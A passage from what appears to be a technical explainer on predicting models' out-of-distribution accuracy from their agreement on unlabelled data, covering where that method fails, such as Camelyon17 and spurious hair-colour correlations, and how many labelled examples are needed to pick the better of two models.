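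$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

The agreement line had about the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$ as the accuracy line, and a developer can estimate them without labels. For satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121. It predicts an OOD accuracy of 54.8% for a model with 60% ID accuracy, while the actual accuracy line gives 53.1%.

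Agreement can also show whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. On Camelyon17, where ID accuracy is a poor predictor (R² of 0.26), agreement was about equally scattered (R² of 0.23). A developer who saw this scatter would know not to rely on validation accuracy, but would not know how to choose a model instead.

When the line is clear, the simplest version of the method ranks the models exactly as validation accuracy does, so it can't separate models with equal validation accuracy. A second version also uses each model's agreement with the others, so it can change the ranking. Its average error in predicting OOD accuracy was 1.3 percentage points on the satellite images and 5.5 on Camelyon17.

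*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network often agree too much on new data for their agreement to predict accuracy well, because they make the same mistakes. Starting each run with different random weights in the final layer reliably solved this, but changing only the order of the training data did not. The average relative error in predicted accuracy on corrupted photographs was 15% with different starting weights and 37% with different data orders.

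*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the agreement method and nine others on 29 OOD datasets, with 1,444 models in all. The rank correlation between the agreement method's predictions and OOD accuracy was 0.991 on one set of corrupted photographs and 0.81 on Amazon reviews. It was only 0.16 for recognising hair colour in pictures of blond men, who were rare in the training data, and −0.64 on Camelyon17. Methods based on model confidence, which had given mixed results in the *VISFIS* study, also failed on some datasets.

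The hair-colour result shows a basic weakness in relying on agreement between models. If most of the candidates have learned to associate blond hair with women, they will agree with each other and make the same mistakes. Agreement can therefore fail under the spurious correlations that judging the plausibility of explanations was supposed to expose.

### A few labelled examples

Agreement between the parenthesis models would have shown that they fell into groups, but not which group was right. Two labelled strings would almost have been enough to identify the right group. A model that counts symbols classifies both `())(` and `))((` as true, one that checks nesting classifies both as false, and one that uses the first symbol classifies only `())(` as true. Since few models follow a rule perfectly, a developer would need somewhat more than two strings.

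A very small labelled sample from the new setting can reveal a large difference between models. Given ten labelled subject-object swaps, the worst of the 100 BERT models would get them all wrong, while the best (66% accurate) would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of doing so.

Small differences need many more labels. Suppose one model is more accurate than another by $\delta$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $d$ of the examples. With $n$ labelled examples, the chance of choosing the better model is roughly

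$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{d - \delta^2}}\right)$$

If two sentiment classifiers differ by one percentage point and $d$ is 5%, the chance is about 67% with 100 labelled reviews. Reaching 95% takes about 1,350 reviews.

A developer with plenty of unlabelled reviews can save work by labelling only those on which the two classifiers disagree, because the others can't affect the comparison. With two possible labels, exactly one classifier is right whenever they disagree. Only about 68 of the 1,350 reviews would need labels. Labelling them may take less work than marking rationales on 50 reviews, and it measures the difference in accuracy directly. But it requires reviews from the new setting, which a developer choosing a model in advance may not have.
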